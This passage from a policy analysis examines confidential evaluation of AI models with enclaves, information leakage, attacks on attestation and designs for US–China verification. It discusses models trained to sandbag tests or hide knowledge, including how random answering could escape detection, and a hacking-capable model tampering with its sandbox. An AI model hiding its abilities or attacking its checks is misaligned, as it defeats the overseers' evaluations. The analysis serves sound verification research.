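They state that the enclave costs 21.7 times as much as the AI chip. Their own prices imply about 48 times, and 21.7 is roughly the figure for ordinary processors without an enclave. Either way, most of the cost comes from the slow processors, and the enclave itself multiplies it by 2.2. They expect a finished system on suitable AI chips to cost perhaps five times as much as normal, which is far more pessimistic than Nvidia's figure.

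### The American government's trials

CAISI has started to work on the same problem. In March 2026 it announced a research agreement with OpenMined to use PySyft for evaluations that protect both AI developers and the owners of test data. NIST says the work is meant to inform voluntary standards and best practices, including for measuring how much AI improves workers' productivity. The announcement describes plans, not results, and doesn't mention classified questions. But if CAISI's staff learn to run such tests on harmless subjects, they could presumably help another agency run them with classified questions.

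Another part of NIST takes a simpler approach. Its AI Technology Evaluation programme, which NIST (2026) launched in July, tests models in a sequestered environment, closed off from outsiders. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* explains that participants can provide either data or models. Model providers learn their scores and how they compare with others, while the test data stays out of anyone's training. In the first three tasks, models analyse images in quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*.

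This protects the questions by bringing the model to them, much as NNSA did with Claude. A company that joins has to rely on NIST's rules and staff to protect its model. Many companies would probably accept that for a model already on the market, but perhaps not for one still secret.

### Measuring what a result reveals

Even a perfect enclave has to release the result, from which each side can learn something about the other's secret. Information theory limits how much they can learn. A result that can take *N* different values reveals at most log₂ *N* bits, where one bit is the answer to a single yes-or-no question. A score on 100 equally weighted questions can take 101 values, from 0 to 100, so it reveals at most log₂ 101, or about 6.7 bits.

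| What the enclave releases | Most it can reveal in one run |
|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 1 bit |
| A score in one of ten bands | 3.3 bits |
| A score out of 100 | 6.7 bits |
| A separate mark for each of 100 questions | 100 bits |
| The text of 100 answers, 500 tokens each | About 830,000 bits |

The last row assumes that the model chooses each token from a vocabulary of 100,000. The limits for repeated runs add up, so ten scores could reveal up to 67 bits. The actual leak is usually smaller. If both sides are already 99% sure that the model will pass, a pass-or-fail result reveals only 0.08 bits on average.

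By these numbers, trying to steal a whole model through its scores seems hopeless. The compressed Llama has about 32 billion bits of weights, so a cheating inspector who could encode weights in the score would need almost five billion runs. Small secrets are easier to steal. A 128-bit encryption key would take only 20 runs, and an inspector who already had an encrypted copy of the weights could then decrypt them. The sandbox should keep the marking code away from any keys, and the two sides should also limit the number of runs.

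A cheating host could use scores to learn about the questions. If it submitted a model that knew one subject well and nothing else, the score would show roughly how many questions concerned that subject. Repeating this with other subjects would show roughly what the whole test covers. The inspector can prevent this by testing only models that the company really intends to release, by giving the host a pass or fail instead of a score, or by telling the host nothing.

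The same arithmetic applies to the NSA's threshold. If the threshold is one of 100 possible scores, seven yes-or-no answers are enough to find it (log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6). To do this, the company must be able to estimate its models' scores accurately and have enough suitable models to submit.

NNSA's feedback on Anthropic's filter revealed more bits of information than a score would have. A label of harmful or benign reveals at most one bit, so labels for 316 prompts could reveal up to 316 bits. The number of bits doesn't measure the harm, however. An adversary would learn very little from 300 labels on obviously harmful or harmless prompts, but could benefit from a single bit that confirms a weapon design. The inspector has to limit the number of bits and consider which questions they answer.

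Information can also leak through the time at which a test ends. If a cheating host can see that time to the nearest second within a one-hour period, there are 3,600 possible times, which can carry up to 11.8 bits, more than the score does. Long questions take longer to process, so the time might reveal something about them. The simplest remedy is to release every result at a fixed time, even if the test finishes earlier.

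### Answers that need an expert

Multiple-choice questions suit an enclave because marking them takes no judgment. The program compares each letter with the answer key, and only the total has to leave the enclave. But most of what NNSA would want to know, such as whether Claude can find the error in a plan, requires longer answers.

Schnabl and colleagues automatically scored one set of longer answers, the model's summaries, by their similarity to a reference text. The compressed Llama scored about 0.47 and the fuller version about 0.58. This sort of measure is of little use for weapons questions, because it would still give a high score to an answer that names the wrong material in one crucial sentence and would mark down a correct answer reached by an unusual route.

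The enclave could instead run a second language model as the judge, using the inspector's secret answers as a guide. Both sides would have to agree on the judge, and running it would take extra memory and computing time. A cheating host could train its model to write in a style that the judge underrates, so that dangerous answers looked harmless. The inspector could estimate the judge's error rate beforehand by testing it on answers that human experts had already marked, but a model with an unusual style might still fool the judge.

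In the Google trial, the enclave returned Gemini's answers to AVERI in encrypted form, and AVERI's staff decrypted and graded them. Human grading is probably the most reliable method for difficult questions, but it releases hundreds of thousands of bits instead of seven. The release mattered little for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, since any customer can collect its answers. A company would be more cautious with an unreleased model or one without refusals, because a competitor or an attacker could learn a lot from thousands of its answers.

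Human marking also leaves a gap in the proof, because the attestation can show that a particular model wrote the answers but not that the grader marked them fairly. Google couldn't see the prompts or the answers, so it couldn't check AVERI's marks. Two graders could work independently and publish commitments to their marks before comparing them, which would at least prevent them from adjusting their marks to agree. A third expert, acceptable to both sides, could re-mark a random sample. For nuclear questions, that expert would need a Q clearance or similar clearance, and the host might not know anyone who has one.

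Red teaming is harder still, because the tester reads each answer before choosing the next question. Scher and Thiergart note that good evaluations may require an inspector to fine-tune the model or examine its internal workings. An enclave could in principle allow this, but the two sides would have to agree on which programs the inspector may run and what those programs may output. Scher and Thiergart suggest that having people work in a secure data centre might suit such tests better.

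Tests of hacking ability raise a further problem because a capable model might attack the test itself. Trask and colleagues speculate that if a model tried to change its weights or its sandbox, the enclave's fingerprint would no longer match and the test would stop. This seems optimistic, because the attestation they describe records software as it loads. To catch later changes, an inspector would need the enclave to keep checking while the model runs.

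### Alternatives to an enclave

Cryptographers have also developed methods that don't depend on a trusted chip, but these are much slower, and each leaves part of the problem unsolved. Two older approaches, a secure building and a trusted person, work for a model of any size.

| Method | What it hides | What it proves | Cost for a large model | A model it has handled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave | Weights and questions, if the chip is secure | Which software and files the chip ran | From a few per cent extra to several times the normal cost | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
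| Secure multiparty computation | Weights and questions | Little, unless both sides follow the rules | Minutes or more per token | Llama, 7 billion parameters |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Weights, but not questions | That a particular model gave the answer | Minutes or more per proof | Llama, 13 billion parameters |
| Data centre that both sides trust | Weights and questions, if the staff and building are secure | Whatever the inspectors can check on site | Normal computing, plus the building and guards | Any size |
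| Human go-between | Weights and questions from the other side, but not from the go-between | Nothing beyond the person's word | Mostly staff time | Any size |

In secure multiparty computation, the two sides split every secret number into random parts. To hide the number 7, for example, one side might hold 12 and the other −5, and neither part reveals the 7 by itself. The two sides can add secret numbers by each adding their own parts, but they have to exchange messages to multiply them, and a language model performs billions of multiplications for each token.

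*BumbleBee* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) took about 14 minutes to produce one token from a Llama model with 7 billion parameters. A multiple-choice answer may be a single token, so a test of 100 such questions would take about a day, or longer if the questions were long. If each answer were 500 tokens, the same test would take about 16 months. The method also assumes that both sides follow the procedure, though either may try to learn secrets from the messages it receives. Protecting against a side that sends false messages takes more computation.

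Zero-knowledge proofs, which inspired the Princeton method for warheads, solve a different part of the problem by letting the host prove that an answer came from the model it had committed to. The host runs the model on its own computers, and the inspector can check the proof quickly without learning anything else about the weights. In *zkLLM*, Sun, Li and Zhang (2024) produced such a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. Schnabl and colleagues describe this approach as orders of magnitude slower than their enclave.

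Slow proofs might be acceptable for a short test, but the host has to see the questions to run the model on them, so these proofs can't replace an enclave when the questions are classified. They may be more useful after the test, when an inspector could occasionally send harmless questions to the company's public service and ask for a proof that the tested model had answered them. The company couldn't know in advance which questions the inspector would check.

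A data centre that both sides trust would allow almost any kind of test, including fine-tuning and long conversations. Scher and Thiergart estimate that developing such a centre could take one to six years. They propose limiting how much data can leave the building and employing staff who live on site with little outside contact. The inspector would still need to know that the host had brought the right model, so the commitments would remain useful. Amazon's Top Secret cloud played a similar role for Anthropic and NNSA.

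The two approaches can work together. Classified questions would presumably still have to stay in an approved classified environment, whatever the chip's manufacturer promised about its enclaves. But NNSA could run an enclave inside that environment to protect the AI company's weights from the cloud company and NNSA's own staff. This would have given Anthropic some technical protection for Claude's weights in addition to its agreement. Anthropic could also have had the enclave run only an approved test program, so that nobody could use the copy of Claude for anything else.

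A human go-between can mark long answers and decide what to ask next, which are the tasks enclaves do worst. But people remember what they see, and others can bribe or threaten them. Scher and Thiergart suggest that countries might eventually build an AI system together to act as the go-between. It would question the other side's model, report only the result, and then forget everything, like the millionaires' friend. Both sides would first have to be confident that nobody had hidden a way to make it reveal secrets, and that the tested model's answers couldn't cause it to do so.

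### Whether existing chips are good enough

Scher and Thiergart concluded in 2024 that methods for making outside evaluations secure were "nearly solved in theory for basic evaluations". They warned that existing chips might not be secure enough for tests between states. Nvidia had not designed its enclaves to withstand advanced physical attacks, and AI chips had not had the years of real-world testing needed to justify confidence in them. Scher and Thiergart estimated that enclaves for evaluation would take one to four years to develop.

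The Google trial, less than two years later, supports the optimistic part of this judgment. Two organisations with real secrets ran a basic test, though with less code inspection than the theory requires. But the method is still far from working on the largest models. Scher and Thiergart had noted that Nvidia's enclaves worked only on a single chip, and Google still used only one, with 80 gigabytes of memory. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter would need 1,000 gigabytes, or at least 13 such chips with encrypted connections between them. Trask and colleagues plan to test a group of connected chips next.

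Later hardware findings support the warning more strongly than the optimism. Schnabl and colleagues cite several ways to attack enclaves, including a 2025 paper on memory aliasing, in which an attacker makes the processor treat two addresses as different when they lead to the same place in memory. In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues published *TEE.fail*, an attack that used less than $1,000 of equipment. They placed a device between a server's processor and its memory to record the encrypted data passing between them. From this data they extracted the secret keys used to sign attestations on up-to-date Intel machines, which let them forge attestations, including for Nvidia's enclaves.

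A forged attestation defeats the procedure, because the host and inspector would send their secrets to a machine that isn't a real enclave. The attack also weakens the argument that the cloud company would need the chip manufacturer's help to cheat, since someone who owns the server and can open it may be able to cheat alone. The Google trial used Intel and Nvidia enclaves in Google's own data centre, so AVERI was relying on Google's honesty as well as on the chips. There's no reason to think that Google attacked its machines.

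This kind of attack requires physical access, so a remote hacker cannot carry it out, but whoever keeps the machine could. The questions are at risk if the host keeps it, and the weights are at risk if the inspector does. Both sides could instead put the machine in a locked room with cameras and guards from each side, which would bring back much of the cost of a trusted data centre, though for a much smaller space.

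Better hardware could reduce the need for guards. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a secure device, attached to AI chips, that could run an evaluation and reveal only its result. Scher and Thiergart describe a version in which a secure processor and the AI chip share an enclosure that destroys the chip if it detects tampering. They thought one form of this hardware could be ready to add to existing chips within two years, but the Google trial used ordinary commercial chips.

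Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on enclaves from several manufacturers, which makes it harder to fake a result but easier to steal a secret. Suppose that two types of enclave each have an independent 10% chance of having been broken. A cheat has to forge the same result on both, so the chance of success is only 1%. A thief needs only one to be broken, so the chance is 19%. An inspector who cares mostly about an honest result should therefore want several types of enclave, while a host who cares mostly about protecting its model's weights should insist on one.

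## What changes when the inspector is a rival state

As far as is publicly known, NNSA tested Claude without using an enclave or publishing a commitment. It could do so because both sides were American. They answered to the same courts, and the government could clear people to see its secrets. Anthropic wanted the tests to work and let its model leave the company's computers, and outsiders had to take NNSA's word for the result. Most of these conditions would be missing if the United States tested a Chinese model or China tested an American one.

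### What the domestic tests relied on

An NNSA employee who leaked Claude's weights could face trial in an American court, and Anthropic has shown that it will sue the government. A Chinese company whose weights the NSA copied would have little hope in an American court, and an American company would probably do no better in China. The two governments could sign a treaty on confidentiality, but if one broke it, the other could only retaliate or stop the inspections, and neither response would get the weights back. Enclaves replace some of the missing legal protection by making theft harder. Commitments and attestations also leave a record of what each side ran, though no court could act on it.

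Security clearances don't work between rival states. A government clears people it believes are loyal to it, so nobody could hold both a Q clearance and its Chinese equivalent. An enclave can replace cleared staff in a multiple-choice test, but not in judging long answers or deciding what to ask next.

Inspectors from a rival state also can't count on the developer's goodwill. Anthropic had little reason to train Claude to fail NNSA's tests. A Chinese developer might have good reason to train its model to fail American tests if a high score could lead to new export controls, and its government could order it to do so. A fingerprint of the model wouldn't reveal this training. Fine-tuning the model might, but inspectors would need either the weights or an enclave that allows training.

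The United States can test many Chinese models without China's cooperation, because their developers publish the weights. NNSA could install Kimi K3 on its own classified computers and fine-tune it on Restricted Data, since that copy would never have to leave those computers. China cannot do the same with Claude or GPT-6 Astra, whose weights are not public. An agreement covering models already released would therefore give China more new information than the United States. The United States would benefit mostly from seeing Chinese models before release.

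The United States is unlikely to give China a copy of an American model's weights to keep, because it already restricts China's access to the chips that run such models. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened those restrictions, including on chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The two sides could put an enclave in a room that both guard, but they have no company that both already trust, as NNSA and Anthropic trusted Amazon.

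Finally, a rival would not accept a bad result on the inspector's word. China might suspect that an American finding was a trade restriction in disguise, and it couldn't check the secret questions for errors. Random selection, which warhead inspectors use to guard against rigged equipment, would help. The inspector could commit to 1,000 questions, and the host could pick 30 at random for its own experts to examine before the test. If a tenth of the questions were faulty, the host would have a 96% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.9³⁰). Revealing those 30 questions would be a small loss for a test of hacking but unacceptable for one on warhead design.

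### Nuclear questions

China already has thermonuclear weapons, so it would learn little from basic test questions about how they work. More detailed questions could show which problems American designers still find difficult. China might also fail to keep the questions secret, and a country without nuclear weapons would gain more from them than China would.

American law makes it very difficult to send such questions to China. Section 144 of the Atomic Energy Act allows the government to share some Restricted Data with other countries for civilian purposes, such as reactor development, but this excludes data on the design and fabrication of weapons. It allows military sharing only with countries that contribute substantially to mutual defence.

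Congress added another exception in 1994. The President may authorise the Energy Department to share Restricted Data that is necessary for "the verification of a treaty", after finding that this would promote the security of both countries without unreasonable risk. The two countries also need a formal agreement, which must go to Congress. The Act could therefore allow an American nuclear test of a Chinese model, but only with a treaty in place and a President willing to defend sending weapons questions to China. Encrypting the questions might not avoid these requirements, because no court has decided whether sending encrypted questions to an enclave counts as communicating them, and the Energy Department would presumably say it does.

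Britain is a different case. In July 1958 Congress amended the Act so that the United States could share weapons information with an ally that had already made "substantial progress" in developing its own weapons. The two countries signed their agreement the next day. The amendment allows sharing when the ally needs the information to improve its weapons, whereas the United States would want to avoid helping China improve its weapons. British weapons scientists could presumably review NNSA's questions and grade a model's answers, so the two allies could test a model together with ordinary clearances and no enclave.

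Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids the five recognised nuclear states to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, and "in any way to assist, encourage, or induce" a non-nuclear state to make or acquire one. The treaty counts China as a nuclear state because it tested a bomb before 1967, so the rule on assistance doesn't cover information that the United States gives China. It does cover information given to countries such as Switzerland and Singapore, which might otherwise make good neutral inspectors. The treaty therefore makes it hard to show the questions to most neutral countries, as the Act does for the rival.

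### Four designs for a test between rivals

Suppose the two governments agree not to allow the release of any model that gives dangerous help with weapons or cyberattacks. They could check compliance in at least four ways.

| Design | What it proves | Who must be trusted | Easiest way to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each state tests its own models with its own secret questions | A particular model got a particular result on a test fixed in advance | The state that wrote and marked the test, and the maker of the chip that signs the result | Write questions that no model can answer |
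| Both use an agreed unclassified test | How the model does on questions that both sides have examined | Whoever runs the test | Train the model to do badly on that kind of question |
| One state's secret questions run on the other's model in an enclave | A particular model got a particular result on the inspector's questions | The chip's maker, and anyone who can open the machine | Break into the enclave, or submit a model that hides its abilities |
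| A third party holds the model and the questions | Whatever the third party reports | The third party's staff and its security | Recruit a member of staff |

If each state tests its own models, no state has to share its secrets, but a rival can't tell whether the test is any good. The state could make the test more believable by running the same secret test on several open models and publishing the scores. If every model scored zero, the rival would know the test was useless. If stronger models scored higher, the test would at least measure some kind of ability, though possibly only general knowledge of physics. This design suits nuclear questions best because each government already wants to know whether its companies' models could help terrorists build a bomb, so it would have a reason to run an honest test even if nobody else were watching.

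An agreed unclassified test has the opposite weakness. Both sides can check the questions, but the answers may reveal little about secret knowledge. To find out, NNSA could privately give a dozen open models both its classified questions and the agreed ones, and see whether the same models did well on both. China could do the same with its own secrets. If both governments found a close match, they could adopt the test without showing each other why they trusted it. They would have to repeat the comparison as models improved, because the test couldn't distinguish between models once they all passed it.

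An enclave in a jointly guarded room is a reasonable choice for cyber tests but a poor one for nuclear tests, largely because nuclear questions must stay secret for decades. The NSA could build a new practice network for each test of hacking ability. If the network used no undisclosed software flaws and its details leaked a week later, the agency would only have to build another. But a spy could record encrypted nuclear questions on their way to the enclave and decrypt them years later, if someone found a way to break the encryption.

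A neutral third party could grade long answers and ask follow-up questions, but the two governments disagree about what kind of body to trust. China wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes President Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation". To grade nuclear answers, the third party would also need its own weapons designers, and the states that have them are hardly neutral. A third party might be more useful if it held neither secret and only guarded the room containing the enclave.

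### Models that the host never submits

All four designs test only the models that a host submits, so a state could submit a harmless model and hide a more capable one. Proposals for verifying AI agreements therefore treat evaluations as a small part of a larger system. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, divides the problem into four tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that a state used its declared computing to train and run models as it claimed, use evaluations to confirm that those models have the required properties, account for all the computing in known data centres, and look for hidden data centres.

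One of the paper's examples is a rule that developers must test how far a new model increases access to weapons of mass destruction, and must deal with any unmanageable risk before releasing it widely. To enforce such rules, Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of checks: security features built into AI chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors that measure such things as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and ordinary spying. The paper covers only projects that use thousands of chips for months, so these checks could miss a state fine-tuning a dangerous model on a few chips.

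The checks that depend on people could start soonest, but it is unclear how well they would work, because a state may be able to keep its staff loyal and silent. According to the paper, states could probably get around the technical checks until researchers make substantial progress. One problem with the built-in features is that the inspector may not trust the supplier. China would distrust an attestation signed by an American company's chip, and the United States would distrust one signed by a Chinese company's chip.

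Scher and Thiergart ask how the United States and China could each verify that the other was keeping an agreement on AI. They name three difficulties with evaluations: ensuring that the inspector tests the right model, protecting both sides' secrets, and making the tests effective. They warn that even if the first two are solved, inspectors may remain unable to verify many important properties of a model, because the science of evaluation is young. They think more physical access can often make up for missing technology. For example, inspectors could count the chips in a data centre and install cameras long before chips can report on themselves.

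Much of this system would be unnecessary for a promise that covers only public releases. A hidden model in a government laboratory may be dangerous, but the public can't ask it about bombs. To verify the narrower promise, an inspector has to show that the tested model is the one on sale, which is much easier than showing that no other model exists.

### A trial with an invented secret

Baker and colleagues call for pilot programmes and for attackers to try to break the proposed methods. An American and a Chinese research institute could do both using a secret of no real value, much as Britain and Norway practised on an imaginary warhead. They would need an organiser that both accept, a small open model and one server. American chip controls probably wouldn't prevent such an exercise, because Google's trial ran on Nvidia's H100 and AsiaOne reports that China can buy the newer H200 under licence.

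The trial could work as follows:

1. The organiser invents a handbook for an imaginary machine, containing 200 facts that appear nowhere else, and gives it only to the inspector.
2. The organiser makes 70 copies of the model. It trains 30 on the handbook and 30 on unrelated invented text. It teaches the other ten the handbook and then trains them to hide what they know.
3. The host receives all 70 copies without learning which is which. The organiser also hides a random 128-bit string in the host's files as a secret for the host to protect.
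4. The inspector picks 100 of the facts at random and writes a four-option question about each. Both sides publish their commitments.
5. An enclave tests every copy and releases only whether it flagged the copy as knowing the handbook. In five extra runs, the host follows secret instructions to swap in a different model.
6. Throughout the tests, engineers on each side try to steal the other's secret.
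7. Afterwards the organiser shows the host the handbook and asks it to pick the 100 facts that the questions covered.

A copy that hasn't learned the handbook should get about 25 questions right by guessing, with a standard deviation of 4.3. The enclave flags any copy that scores at least 40 or at most 10, which would happen by luck less than once in 1,000 tests. A copy that has learned 60 of the 100 facts should score about 70. If it deliberately answers those 60 questions wrong, it should score about 10, from guesses on the other 40. A low score can therefore expose a clumsy attempt to hide knowledge, but a copy that answers every question at random will score about 25 and probably avoid detection.

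The institutes should agree beforehand on what counts as failure, for example:

| Measurement | The trial fails if |
|---|---|
| 30 copies that know the handbook and answer honestly | The test misses any of them |
| 30 copies that don't know it | The test flags more than one |
| Ten copies trained to hide it | The test misses more than two |
| Five swapped models | The test accepts any of them |
| The inspector's questions | The host correctly picks at least 61 of the 100 facts |
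| The host's string | The inspector recovers it |
| Disputes | The records can't settle a disagreement over a result |

The host should pick about 50 of the facts correctly by guessing, and would reach 61 less than once in 500 attempts, so this measurement can detect a partial leak as well as a complete one. The 128-bit string tests for leaks to the inspector. The 75 results can carry at most 75 bits, so an inspector who recovered all 128 must have also obtained information some other way.

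The test will probably miss more than two of the copies that hide their knowledge. If so, the method would suit only hosts with no reason to cheat, unless the inspector could also fine-tune the models. Even with a perfect score on the 30 honest copies, the true miss rate could be as high as 9.5%, by the formula used earlier for NNSA's trials. The institutes should then repeat the trial with a new handbook and let the host's engineers open the server, because a state could open a machine on its own territory. They should also swap roles, since each government will want to see the method as both inspector and host.

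### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China have started to talk about AI risks, but they have not announced any talks about inspecting each other's models. In Beijing in May 2026, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to open a dialogue between their governments. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said then that the two sides would set up a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. The two governments held a first session in September as part of their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

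Later that month Xi visited Washington, and the two governments formally announced the dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. Neither quoted passage mentions testing, and the two are almost identical except that the American one refers to "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI.

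If an AI agent from one country breaks into computers in the other, as OpenAI's agents did to an Australian government site, the first government could use the incident channel to explain that it was an accident. But The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* points out that the channel's value depends on details such as what counts as an incident and who answers at each end. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says that both countries would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and that the channel's survival will depend on how it protects sensitive information.

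On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Each country could do this by describing its methods, without giving the other access to a model or a secret test question. The same day, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said officials had talked at a technical level but had nothing to announce (IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio*).

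Chinese officials apparently wanted to settle definitions first. A person involved in the negotiations described the plans for November to the Chinese commentary account 玉渊谭天 (*玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*). The two sides would discuss how to classify and grade AI risks, which incidents to report and how quickly, and what should happen if a country failed to report them. A shared grading of risks would also help with testing, because two governments need to agree on which risks worry them before they can agree on a pass mark.

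Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. In the Chinese account, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety risks and keep AI under human control (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)).

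The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the two governments set the next session of the dialogue for 27 November. The Straits Times quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution as saying that an arms control treaty for AI is very unlikely for the foreseeable future. A trial with an invented secret would not need a treaty and would fit within the exchange of testing methods that Bessent described.
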